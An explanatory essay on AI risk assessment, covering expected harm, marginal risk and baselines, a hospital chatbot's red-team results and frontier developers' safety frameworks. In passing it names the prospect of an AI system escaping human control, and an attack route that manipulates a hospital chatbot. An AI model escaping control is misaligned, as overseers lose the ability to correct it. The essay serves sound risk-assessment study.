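# Why the risks of AI systems are hard to assess

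## What does it mean to assess the risk of an AI system?

Assessing the risk of an AI system means working out what harm it could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the main goal as "to understand the severity and likelihood of a potential harm". Developers assess risk before they release a model, organisations before they adopt one, and regulators when they decide which rules should apply. Most of the methods come from older fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, but they only partly fit AI.

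In April 2026 Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, began offering its patients a chatbot called PatientGPT. *Hospitals roll out chatbots* (Palmer, 2026) describes how it works. K Health, a clinical AI company partly owned by Hartford, built the tool, which draws on the patient's own medical records. It answers general medical questions from a large body of medical knowledge. When patients describe their own symptoms, as happened about a third of the time in early testing, it switches to brisker questions taken partly from fixed clinical flowcharts. It then directs the patient to an emergency room, urgent care, a telehealth visit or their own doctor.

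The hospital can't answer "Is it safe to give to patients?" until it specifies who will use the chatbot, what they will use it for, and how often. Fierce Healthcare's *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT* describes a first rollout to a limited number of adults, while Palmer reports a launch to tens of thousands of established patients. The use matters because explaining a cholesterol result is a different task from deciding whether chest pain can wait until Monday. Frequency matters because a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will probably never appear in a small trial but will occur regularly in a busy service.

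A risk assessment also depends on what the system is compared with. Padmanabhan Premkumar, who heads Hartford's medical group, argued to Palmer that patients already face risks in today's health care, and that a system they trust is better for them than "a random chatbot". That comparison is reasonable if those patients would otherwise have asked ChatGPT, but it favors the system if they would have phoned a nurse. Study results also need a baseline. Scientific American reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which people diagnosing a hypothetical condition with a chatbot's help reached the right conclusion only about a third of the time. Whether this counts against chatbots depends on how the same people would have done without one.

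### Harm, hazard and expected harm

Harm is damage to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a chatbot's tendency to give patients false reassurance about their symptoms. It does no damage until it reaches someone or something. Exposure means the people or things the hazard can reach, in this case the patients who ask the chatbot about symptoms. Vulnerability means how easily those people or things are harmed. A patient with a failing immune system who stays at home with a fever is more vulnerable than a healthy student would be.

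Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk managers use "likelihood" and "probability" interchangeably, though statisticians do not. Hazard and risk are also easy to confuse. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) illustrates the difference with a language model whose biased output favours some groups over others. The biased output is the hazard. The risk depends on how likely that output is to lead to something worse, such as discrimination or incitement that injures several people, and on how serious those injuries would be.

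Expected harm combines likelihood and severity in one figure. The analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its severity and adds up the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

Suppose a medical chatbot makes two kinds of error, with these hypothetical rates and harms. In 1 conversation in 1,000, it sends home a patient who needed prompt care, and the delay adds 5 days of illness. In 1 conversation in 20,000, it misses a real emergency, causing 200 extra days of illness. The expected harm per conversation is 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 days. Over 100,000 conversations, that adds up to 1,500 days: 500 from 100 minor errors and 1,000 from 5 missed emergencies. Missed emergencies account for two thirds of the expected harm, but a trial of 400 conversations would have only about a 2% chance of including one.

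Marginal risk is the change in risk that a system causes relative to a stated baseline, so it depends on the baseline chosen. In the same example, if the patients would have lost 1,800 days by consulting a commercial chatbot, the hospital's chatbot reduces the loss by 300 days. If a nurse's telephone line would have held the loss to 900 days, the hospital's chatbot adds 600.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the basic quantity for judging misuse of AI, as in cyberattacks or weapons development, and separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would occur anyway. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson lists five technical meanings of "risk" and identifies expected harm as the standard one among professional risk analysts.

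### What exactly is under assessment

An AI system is a model (a trained network) together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. In the hospital's case, the system includes the link to medical records, the flowcharts and the route to an appointment. Testing only the model would miss any protection these parts provide and any new errors they introduce.

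Many of the definitions collected in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) leave the boundary between models and systems unclear. The paper found 83 definitions for systems and related terms and 43 for models in academic papers, regulations, standards and policy documents. It also discusses the AlienChat case in China, where a court had to draw that boundary. The court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that components they had added led the model to produce the material.

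AI systems also differ in breadth. A narrow system does one kind of task. For example, a program that marks suspected tumours on X-rays can miss a tumour or flag healthy tissue, and a hospital can count both kinds of error by comparing the program's results with later biopsies. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including ones its developer did not plan for, so testers cannot write out every case in advance. Trevor Berceau directs research and development at Epic, a medical-records company with its own patient chatbot. He told Palmer that a test script can cover the finite number of combinations ordinary software allows, but that the chatbot needed a different approach.

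Testers can measure capability, meaning what a model or system can do under given test conditions. Capability is evidence about risk, but testers cannot tell from a score on a medical examination who will rely on the answers or what will happen to those people afterwards.

### The steps of risk management

Ziosi and colleagues follow international standards in dividing risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Risk assessment consists of identification, analysis and evaluation, though each depends on choices made during planning.

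Assessors set the scope and the criteria during planning. The scope includes the system's intended use, its boundary and the people it affects, as well as foreseeable unintended uses, such as a parent describing a child's symptoms under an adult's account. Several departments usually contribute. For example, Premkumar told HealthLeaders that Hartford's governance of AI tools includes clinical, legal, compliance, safety and cybersecurity elements, among others.

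The criteria define how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold is a level of likelihood and severity above which the organisation or regulator will not accept the risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards and stand in for a level of risk. All such criteria should be set before the results are known, because otherwise people can choose them to fit the results.

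Identification is the search for hazards and the events through which they could cause harm. One simple technique is the hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through a process with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" and ask what each deviation would lead to. For a chatbot that refers patients to care, "no" could mean that a patient gets no referral, and "less" that a patient who needs an ambulance now is sent to a clinic next week. Databases of past AI incidents help too, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that many rely on voluntary reports, which may favour publicised events over the most probable or most severe ones. Developers also use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Testers at Hartford found that the chatbot rated some urgent symptoms too low, directed patients to the wrong level of care, and invented clinical details.

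Analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of what the search has found. PatientGPT's red-team study found failures in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Palmer that such a rate is not abnormal when testers are trying to cause failures, and that a very low one would suggest they had not tried hard enough. But the study did not specify its high-risk scenarios, so nobody outside can turn 8.5% into a rate for ordinary patients. A pilot of 400 real conversations then showed no apparent safety problems. If a third of them concerned the patient's own symptoms, as in the early testing, that is about 130 conversations, and fewer still would have been true emergencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that failing to find risks through red-teaming does not show that they are low. For machines whose parts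 engineers know well, analysts can also use diagrams called fault trees to calculate a probability from the failure rates of components.

Evaluation compares the result with the criteria. K Health's founder, Ran Shaul, said of the pilot, "We think we passed the test." Palmer reports no pass mark, so it is hard to tell what standard the chatbot met. "No serious error in 400 conversations" and "fewer missed emergencies than a nurse's line" are very different standards, and the pilot could test only the first.

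Mitigation reduces the risk until it meets the criteria. The hospital must then assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains, because safeguards can also fail. During the pilot, a clinician monitored every conversation. After launch, Shaul said, clinicians would review a random set of about 20 conversations a day, and a separate AI agent would review them all. At the invented error rates used earlier, roughly one conversation in 950 goes wrong, so clinicians reading 20 a day would see an error about once every seven weeks. Catching nearly all the errors would therefore depend on the reviewing agent. Laurah Turner, a medical educator at the University of Cincinnati, asked what happens to a patient whose urgent symptoms both the chatbot and the agent miss.

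### Measurable risk and uncertainty

These steps require probabilities, which are not always available. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. For example, if an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either yellow or black in an unknown proportion, the chance of drawing red is one third. The chance of drawing yellow is somewhere between zero and two thirds, and calculation cannot narrow that range without more information about the urn's contents.

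Hansson argues that clear cases of risk in this strict sense hardly exist outside textbook examples with fair dice and coins. When people say they know the probabilities, they have usually chosen to simplify. Even when an expert gives an exact figure, the expert may be wrong, and for everyone else that possibility may be a large part of the danger. Bayesian decision theorists hold instead that a rational person should give every statement about the world some probability, so uncertainty can always be expressed in numbers. Hansson objects that this is impractical because human minds cannot manage so many connected probabilities, so people treat most things as settled and reconsider them when the stakes rise. For example, someone who has checked that a revolver is empty will still refuse to let another person point it at their head and pull the trigger.

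A single assessment can involve both kinds of ignorance. Hartford can count how many patients ask about symptoms, and with enough reviewed conversations it can estimate how often the chatbot misjudges common complaints. But it has no comparable record for a future version of the model. In the most extreme case, called deep uncertainty, analysts cannot agree on the probabilities or even list the possible outcomes.

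### Where assessment works well

Flood risk is easier to assess than the risk of an AI system. On a well-studied river, engineers may have a century of yearly peak flows, although a changing climate and new building upstream make old floods a poorer guide to new ones. From this record they estimate the "100-year flood", the level that the water has a 1% chance of reaching in any given year. A house at that level has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). Surveyors can map the edges of the floodplain, and owners and insurers agree that a ruined ground floor is a loss and roughly what it costs to repair.

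Aircraft engineers can check a crash risk limit of one in a billion per flight-hour by counting the failures of pumps, sensors and engines, which are far more common than crashes, and combining the counts. They cannot simply count crashes, because a single aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300,000 years to log a billion hours. An aircraft has clear boundaries and a documented design, and nobody disputes that a crash is a loss.

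PatientGPT meets these conditions poorly. Its record at launch was a few hundred conversations, its users can type anything, and a supplier can change the model behind such a product. People may even disagree about what counts as a loss, as when one doctor considers a needless trip to the emergency room a harm and another considers it proper caution. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the classical techniques developed around bounded, deterministic systems, and that many safeguards for advanced AI have no sustained record of use.

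"AI risk" is an abstract label for harms as different as a missed diagnosis, a biased loan decision and an engineered pandemic. They differ in so many ways that there is no obvious scale for comparing them all. The size of each harm depends on the technology, the setting and the number of people affected, and the ranking can change with the definition of risk. Some of the gravest harms have no precedent, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely they are.

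## How does the definition of risk change the answer?

Two assessors can have the same figures for an AI system and still disagree about how risky it is, because "risk" has several established meanings. Hansson gives five technical meanings and illustrates each with smoking. The last column of the table applies them to a medical chatbot, using the invented error rates from the hospital example.

| What "risk" means | Smoking | A medical chatbot |
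|---|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not occur | Lung cancer | A missed emergency |
| The cause of such an event | Smoking | The tendency to give false reassurance |
| The probability of such an event | As high as 50% that smoking shortens a smoker's life | 1 in 20,000 conversations |
| The expected value of such events (probability × severity) | A higher total than for any other cause that risk analysts have studied | 0.01 days of illness per conversation |
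| The fact that someone decides with known probabilities | Deciding whether to smoke | Deciding whether to launch, if the hospital knew its error rates |

Probability and expected value can move in opposite directions. Suppose an update halves the rate of missed emergencies to 1 in 40,000 conversations, but the ones that remain are the hardest cases and cause 600 days of illness each instead of 200. The expected harm per conversation then rises from 0.01 to 0.015 days. The company could correctly say that it had halved the risk, meaning the probability, while the hospital's safety officer could correctly object that the risk had risen by 50%, meaning the expected harm.

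An analyst who uses "risk" strictly in its decision-theory sense would leave a new danger off a list of "risks" because nobody knows its probability. A reader who uses the word in its everyday sense might then take the omission to mean that the danger is not serious.

Expected harm became the standard technical meaning of "risk" fairly recently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but risk analysts began to call them "risk" only with the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 report on nuclear power. Some risk analysts now regard this as the only correct use of the word, and much of the AI literature uses it the same way. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for monitoring AI risk continuously, starts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of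 risk as a composite of an event's likelihood and the magnitude of its consequences. That definition leaves open how to combine the two, and *CENTRY* combines them by defining AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. It adds that this risk can change with the data, the computing resources, the algorithm or the conditions of deployment, so it is not a fixed property of a model.

Multiplying harms by their probabilities and adding the results has moral consequences, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so a rule of minimizing expected deaths requires choosing the small chance of the larger disaster and leaves no room for extra caution about disasters. In a second comparison, the rule requires exposing one person to a 90% chance of death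 (0.9 expected deaths) rather than a hundred people to a 1% chance each (1 expected death), though many people would think it fairer to spread the danger.

A defender of expected harm can answer that anyone who departs from it accepts more deaths on average to get something else, and should say what that is and how many lives it is worth. That demand is reasonable, but it doesn't show that avoiding disasters or sharing danger fairly is worth nothing.

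### Two standards, two definitions

Standards bodies have not settled on one definition either. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk-management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Ziosi and colleagues note that this definition covers opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

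For a hospital that offers a chatbot, ISO 31000 would cover a lawsuit, an overspent budget and the chance that the service attracts more patients than planned. An injury to a patient counts through its effect on the hospital's objectives, which works if patient safety is one of them. A company whose only objective was revenue could apply the same definition and count an injury to a stranger only as far as it cost the company money.

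The difference matters when the organisation chooses a remedy. In ISO 31000, "risk treatment" includes transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it. A hospital that buys liability insurance has treated its own risk, but the insurance does not protect a patient whose heart attack the chatbot misses. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues do not count such measures as mitigation.

Guide 51's definition of risk counts the injured patient but leaves out the benefits. If a chatbot persuades a hundred people to see a doctor in time, the assessment misses that benefit unless the assessor also estimates what would have happened without the chatbot. The definition is also awkward to apply to harms other than injury or damage. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who see serious difficulties in translating violations of fundamental rights into the terms of risk management.

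Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51's definition priority because their subject is safety, which seems right for anyone whose job is to protect the public. A hospital deciding whether to use a chatbot also has to weigh the benefits, so it cannot rely on that definition alone.

### Who chooses the definition?

When analysts in the early 1980s compared six competing energy technologies, their order of riskiness depended on the definition of risk. A definition that gives more weight to one kind of consequence favours the technologies that cause less of it, so people who disagree about what matters will disagree about the ranking. (How to weigh unlike harms against each other is a problem of its own.)

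The definition of risk can change the answer even when everyone is counting the same kind of harm. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, take an example from the risk analysts Wilson and Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much less risky as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly riskier as measured by accidental deaths per employee. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 10,000 miners dig 10 million tons a year and 10 of them die. New machinery then lets 5,000 miners dig the same amount, and 6 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 1 to 0.6, while deaths per thousand miners have risen from 1 to 1.2.

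Kunreuther and Slovic think that deaths per ton of coal suits a national planner, who needs a certain amount of coal, and that deaths per worker may matter more to a labour leader. People assessing AI systems face the same choice. If a medical chatbot's error rate falls from 1 to 0.6 per thousand conversations while its average user goes from two conversations a year to four, yearly errors per thousand users rise from 2 to 2.4. A developer would naturally report the rate per conversation, but a patient might care more about the chance of being harmed over a year.

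Kunreuther and Slovic conclude from such cases that dangers are real but that there is no such thing as "objective risk", because people invented the concept to cope with danger and must use judgement at every stage of applying it. They compare risk to games, which have no universal set of rules, and argue that the parties to a dispute over risk must likewise negotiate which features count, such as probability, fairness, or whether the people exposed have consented. Slovic has also called defining risk an exercise of power, because whoever controls the definition largely controls which policy will look rational. If the mine owners can define risk as deaths per ton, the machinery looks like a safety measure, and the union has to argue against the official figures.

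One reply is that values affect which definition people choose but need not affect how they apply it. Once the owners and the union have agreed to count accidental deaths per thousand miners, anyone with the records will get 1.2, whatever result they wanted. Risk also has an objective side that doesn't depend on belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who doesn't know whether the grass snake is poisonous faces uncertainty but no risk of poisoning, because the species has no poison.

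This reply is convincing for mining accidents, which leave bodies and records to count, but weaker where counting takes judgement. A toxicologist must decide which illnesses to include and what curve relates dose to disease, and Kunreuther and Slovic observe that such choices shape the estimate. Someone testing whether a chatbot gives "meaningful help" to a would-be poisoner must decide how much help is meaningful, and two careful testers could disagree. They can reduce the problem by writing down examples of what counts before they see any results, but the examples will not cover every new case.

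Even the wording of a result affects what people decide. In an experiment that Kunreuther and Slovic describe, people imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read the chances of surviving for various periods, while others read the same figures as chances of dying. For example, "68% will have survived after one year" became "32% will have died". The share who chose radiation was 44% under one wording and 18% under the other. The effect was as strong among physicians as among other people.

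### One pair of systems, several rankings

An invented comparison shows how much the choice of measure can affect the answer. Tool A is widely used software that causes 20 deaths a year, in 20 unrelated accidents. It replaced a practice that caused 30 a year. System B controls something much larger, and each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 50,000 people. That comes to 5 expected deaths a year, and the system it replaced caused 1 a year.

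| Measure | Tool A | System B | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one death in a year | Practically certain | 1 in 10,000 | A |
| Expected deaths per year | 20 | 5 | A |
| Deaths in the worst single event | 1 | 50,000 | B |
| Marginal risk (change in expected deaths per year) | −10 | +4 | B |
| Expected deaths per year from single events that kill more than 50 people | 0 | 5 | B |

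A regulator who could restrict only one of the two would restrict A under the first two measures and B under the other three, even though the facts are undisputed and the arithmetic in every row is correct.

Each measure has advantages. Counting expected deaths gives every life equal weight, whether people die alone or together. Kunreuther and Slovic report that experts tend to judge riskiness by expected deaths per year, while the public also considers dread, control and the potential for catastrophe. They ask whether 50 deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 deaths in one plane crash. One reason to think they are not is that losing a whole town also destroys families, institutions and the means of recovery, which a count of deaths omits. But this is also an argument for counting those losses, and someone who did so could still use expected harm.

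Measuring risk by the worst case ignores probability. By that measure, System B would be just as bad if its yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 10 billion, even though its expected deaths would then be 0.000005 a year. Some laws on catastrophic AI risk count only events above a certain size, which lets an agency concentrate on disasters that ordinary courts and insurers cannot handle. But events just below the threshold then count for nothing, so a system that killed 40 people in each of a hundred accidents would score zero, despite 4,000 deaths.

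The answer can also depend on how many people share the risk. If Tool A serves 10 million people, each of them runs a 2 in a million risk of death per year. If System B endangers only the 50,000 inhabitants of one town, each of them runs a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is fifty times higher, even though B causes fewer expected deaths than A.

Past deaths would be a poor guide to B. It has about a 99% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰) of killing nobody in a century, while Tool A would kill about 2,000 people. An assessor who relied on recorded deaths would almost certainly rank A as worse without having decided what "risk" should mean.

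### Compared with what?

The figure of −10 for Tool A is right only if the old practice would otherwise have kept killing 30 people a year. If a cheap change of procedure would have cut those deaths to 12, Tool A results in 8 more deaths a year instead of 10 fewer.

The idea of marginal risk entered the debate on AI policy largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people adapt to their own uses. It is open if the developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer cannot take it back or see what people do with it. Critics had warned that criminals and terrorists would exploit such models. Kapoor and colleagues asked about the marginal risk of open models, meaning how much danger they add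 to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. A language model may give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, for example, but much of that information is also on the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When they checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, Kapoor and colleagues found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that the studies were not necessarily flawed, but did not by themselves demonstrate an increase in risk.

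Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse and reached different answers. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for security flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Users could adapt open models to depict a particular person, get around the safeguards and run the software on a phone or laptop, and there had already been victims. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. An assessor would have to redo the analysis for the much stronger models of 2026.

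Marginal risk is useful because it describes what a decision would change. Refusing to release a model prevents only the harm that the release would have added. Marginal risk is also usually easier to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to measure their total probability well, but comparisons can be meaningful even when the total is unknown. Other industries also use comparisons. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

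*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, rather than where it creates a new one, such as an AI system that escapes human control. It also advises stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, then adds their effect. It likewise treats loss of control as a case with no such baseline.

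Marginal risk is also used in arguments about how much regulation AI needs. A draft report by a California working group advised policymakers to centre their decisions on it. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) praised that advice for putting AI risks in proper perspective, though it criticised much else in the draft. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further, arguing that governments should depart from the existing rules only once they understand the marginal risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes this as one of several calls to delay regulation until there is more evidence. Casado's condition puts the burden of proof on those who want new rules. If six of seven studies fail to establish the marginal risk, this condition could keep the rules unchanged for a long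 time, even though an unmeasured risk may turn out to be large.

### Four baselines

Developers have compared their models with no AI at all, with the tools people already have, with their own previous model, and with competitors' models. The choice of comparison can decide how much risk a model appears to add. Suppose that, once a new model is out, a certain kind of attack will kill an expected 130 people a year. The expected number would be 100 in a world without AI, 115 with only search engines and some older free models, 124 if the company's previous model were the best available, and 130 if a competitor had already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The marginal risk of the new model is then 30, 15, 6 or 0 deaths a year, depending on the comparison.

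The comparison with no AI measures how much AI as a whole has added to the danger. To estimate this, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* draws on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. Researchers can also run an "uplift" study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that these studies typically compare a model's output with what people can find by searching the internet. But if the search engine now uses AI to answer queries, the "no AI" group is using AI too.

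A comparison with existing tools, including other AI models, is more relevant to a developer's decision about whether to release a model, because it estimates what holding the model back would achieve. A company's own previous model is the most convenient baseline, since the company can run identical tests on both. But a small difference between them is reassuring only if the older model was safe enough.

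Competitors' models are the most disputed baseline. Williams and colleagues found thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may respond if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework itself requires OpenAI to confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

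Meta's framework is stricter about what counts as a dangerous model. A model crosses Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two models are equally dangerous, neither might cross the threshold, because the catastrophe could happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who has spent time in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

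### How the total can rise unnoticed

GAMAB works in transport partly because a new train usually replaces an old one. If every replacement is at least as safe as its predecessor, the total risk for a given amount of travel does not rise. A new AI model is often used alongside existing ones, and those existing models may not have been safe enough for a regulator to approve.

Suppose a rule allows each release to raise expected deaths by up to 5% over the level created by the models already available. If each release uses the full allowance, the first raises expected deaths from 100 to 105 a year, the second to a little over 110, and the fifteenth to 208. Expected deaths have then more than doubled, even though every release met the rule. If the limit were measured from the original 100, the second release would have broken it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls such comparisons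 between successive open models "a slippery slope" and warns of exponential growth in risk.

Mortality statistics might not reveal an increase in deaths soon enough. By Hansson's rule of thumb, studies of disease can reliably detect an increase only if it is about 10% or more of the existing rate. A single 5% increase would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, and several more models would be in use by the time the accumulated increase was clear.

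*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also describes how each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. This can happen when developers compare a new model to a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state it and prepare to reduce the cumulative risk before it gets too high.

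Williams and colleagues add that matching a careless competitor can immediately raise the total risk. A terrorist may not know that the competitor's model is more dangerous, may find it hard to switch, or may get more help from using both models than from either alone. Accidents depend on the number of users, so a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms a second set of patients. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such independent models escapes is almost 2%. The company must also judge a competitor's model from outside, although it may struggle to judge its own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

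Companies have a serious argument for taking competitors into account. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. It changed this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one careful developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

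Whether that argument is right depends on what competitors would do, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to assume the worst of them. Every developer can also make the same argument at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Anthropic has adopted some checks on this reasoning. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If it finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part, the risk report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These rules make the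 total risk harder to ignore but do not cap it, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the industry on its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar gap across the industry. Every company it reviewed scored below 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would tolerate.

A baseline with a fixed date would at least stop the comparison from drifting. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. In the invented series of fifteen releases, a fixed baseline would show a total increase of 108% by the last release, instead of a 5% step. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to use each year. Although researchers can keep volunteers from using AI during an experiment, they cannot recreate the habits,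 websites and search engines of 2023.

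## Why is it hard to turn "AI risk" into something that can be measured?

After choosing a definition of risk and a baseline, an assessor still needs something to measure, and "AI risk" is too abstract to measure directly. Assessors make it more specific in steps, moving from AI risk in general to a category, then to a scenario, and finally to an indicator that someone can observe, such as a test score. Each step makes a claim easier to check but leaves something out.

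### From a category to a test score

Cyber misuse, the use of AI to attack computer systems, is one category of AI risk. Focusing on it excludes risks such as biased loan decisions and missed diagnoses, so the assessor knows which experts to ask. But a single estimate of the risk would still mean very little, because the category covers both a teenager who sends fake delivery messages and a government that sabotages a power grid.

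A scenario specifies an actor, a target and a method. For example, a five-person criminal gang uses a language model to break into a regional hospital's network, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. The assessor can then ask how many such gangs exist, how often they try, how many hospitals keep backups, and how much a week without records costs. But the scenario leaves out every other attacker, target and method. If ransom attacks on hospitals caused 5% of the harm from cyber misuse, a safeguard that halved those attacks would reduce the total harm by only 2.5%, and by less if the gangs attacked schools instead.

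Suppose that, as an indicator of risk, testers give a model 100 exercises in breaking into practice networks, and it completes 60. They can run the same exercises on next month's model and compare the results. But the exercises don't include criminal gangs, police or hospital employees who might notice something odd. If the next model completes 80, the score has risen by a third, but attacks on hospitals might rise by far more or hardly at all. They might hardly rise if, for example, gangs already break in easily and only have trouble negotiating several ransoms at once.

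Estimating the risk from the score requires adding back everything that was left out when the risk was narrowed to something a test could measure. Quantitative risk models are meant to do this. A developer who simply publishes the 60% under the heading "cyber risk" has not done it.

The choice of indicator also affects what people do about a risk. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out that measurement choices shape what counts as a risk, how severe it seems and how people judge possible remedies. In the hospital example, a safeguard that makes the model refuse to break into networks would lower the test score, but teaching staff to recognise fake phone calls would not change it, even if the training prevented more attacks.

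### Overlapping categories

The categories of AI risk are untidy. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt to organize them. By March 2026, its database, hosted at MIT, held 1,725 entries from 74 published frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Even in this scheme, the hospital attack fits several categories. The attack itself belongs under "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", and the model's ability to break into networks belongs under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which includes cyber-offence. If the gang got in by manipulating the hospital's own chatbot, the case also belongs under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks".

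Overlap between subdomains does little harm in a checklist, where finding the same danger twice is better than missing it, but it inflates a total. If three teams each estimate the losses in a different subdomain, and all three include the same $40 million from hospital attacks, adding their estimates counts those losses as $120 million.

The terms are also ambiguous. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can refer either to a model that leaks personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Of the 74 documents, 27 did not specify what kind of AI they covered. The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so two organisations that have both assessed "AI risk" may have examined quite different things.

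The 1,725 entries listed by Slattery and colleagues include both categories and their subcategories, and many overlap, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), so there are fewer than 1,725 separate dangers. Slattery and colleagues also did not record how likely or severe each risk is. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from AI systems interacting with each other, but this measures how much attention those risks have received, not how large they are.

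### Does the test measure what its name promises?

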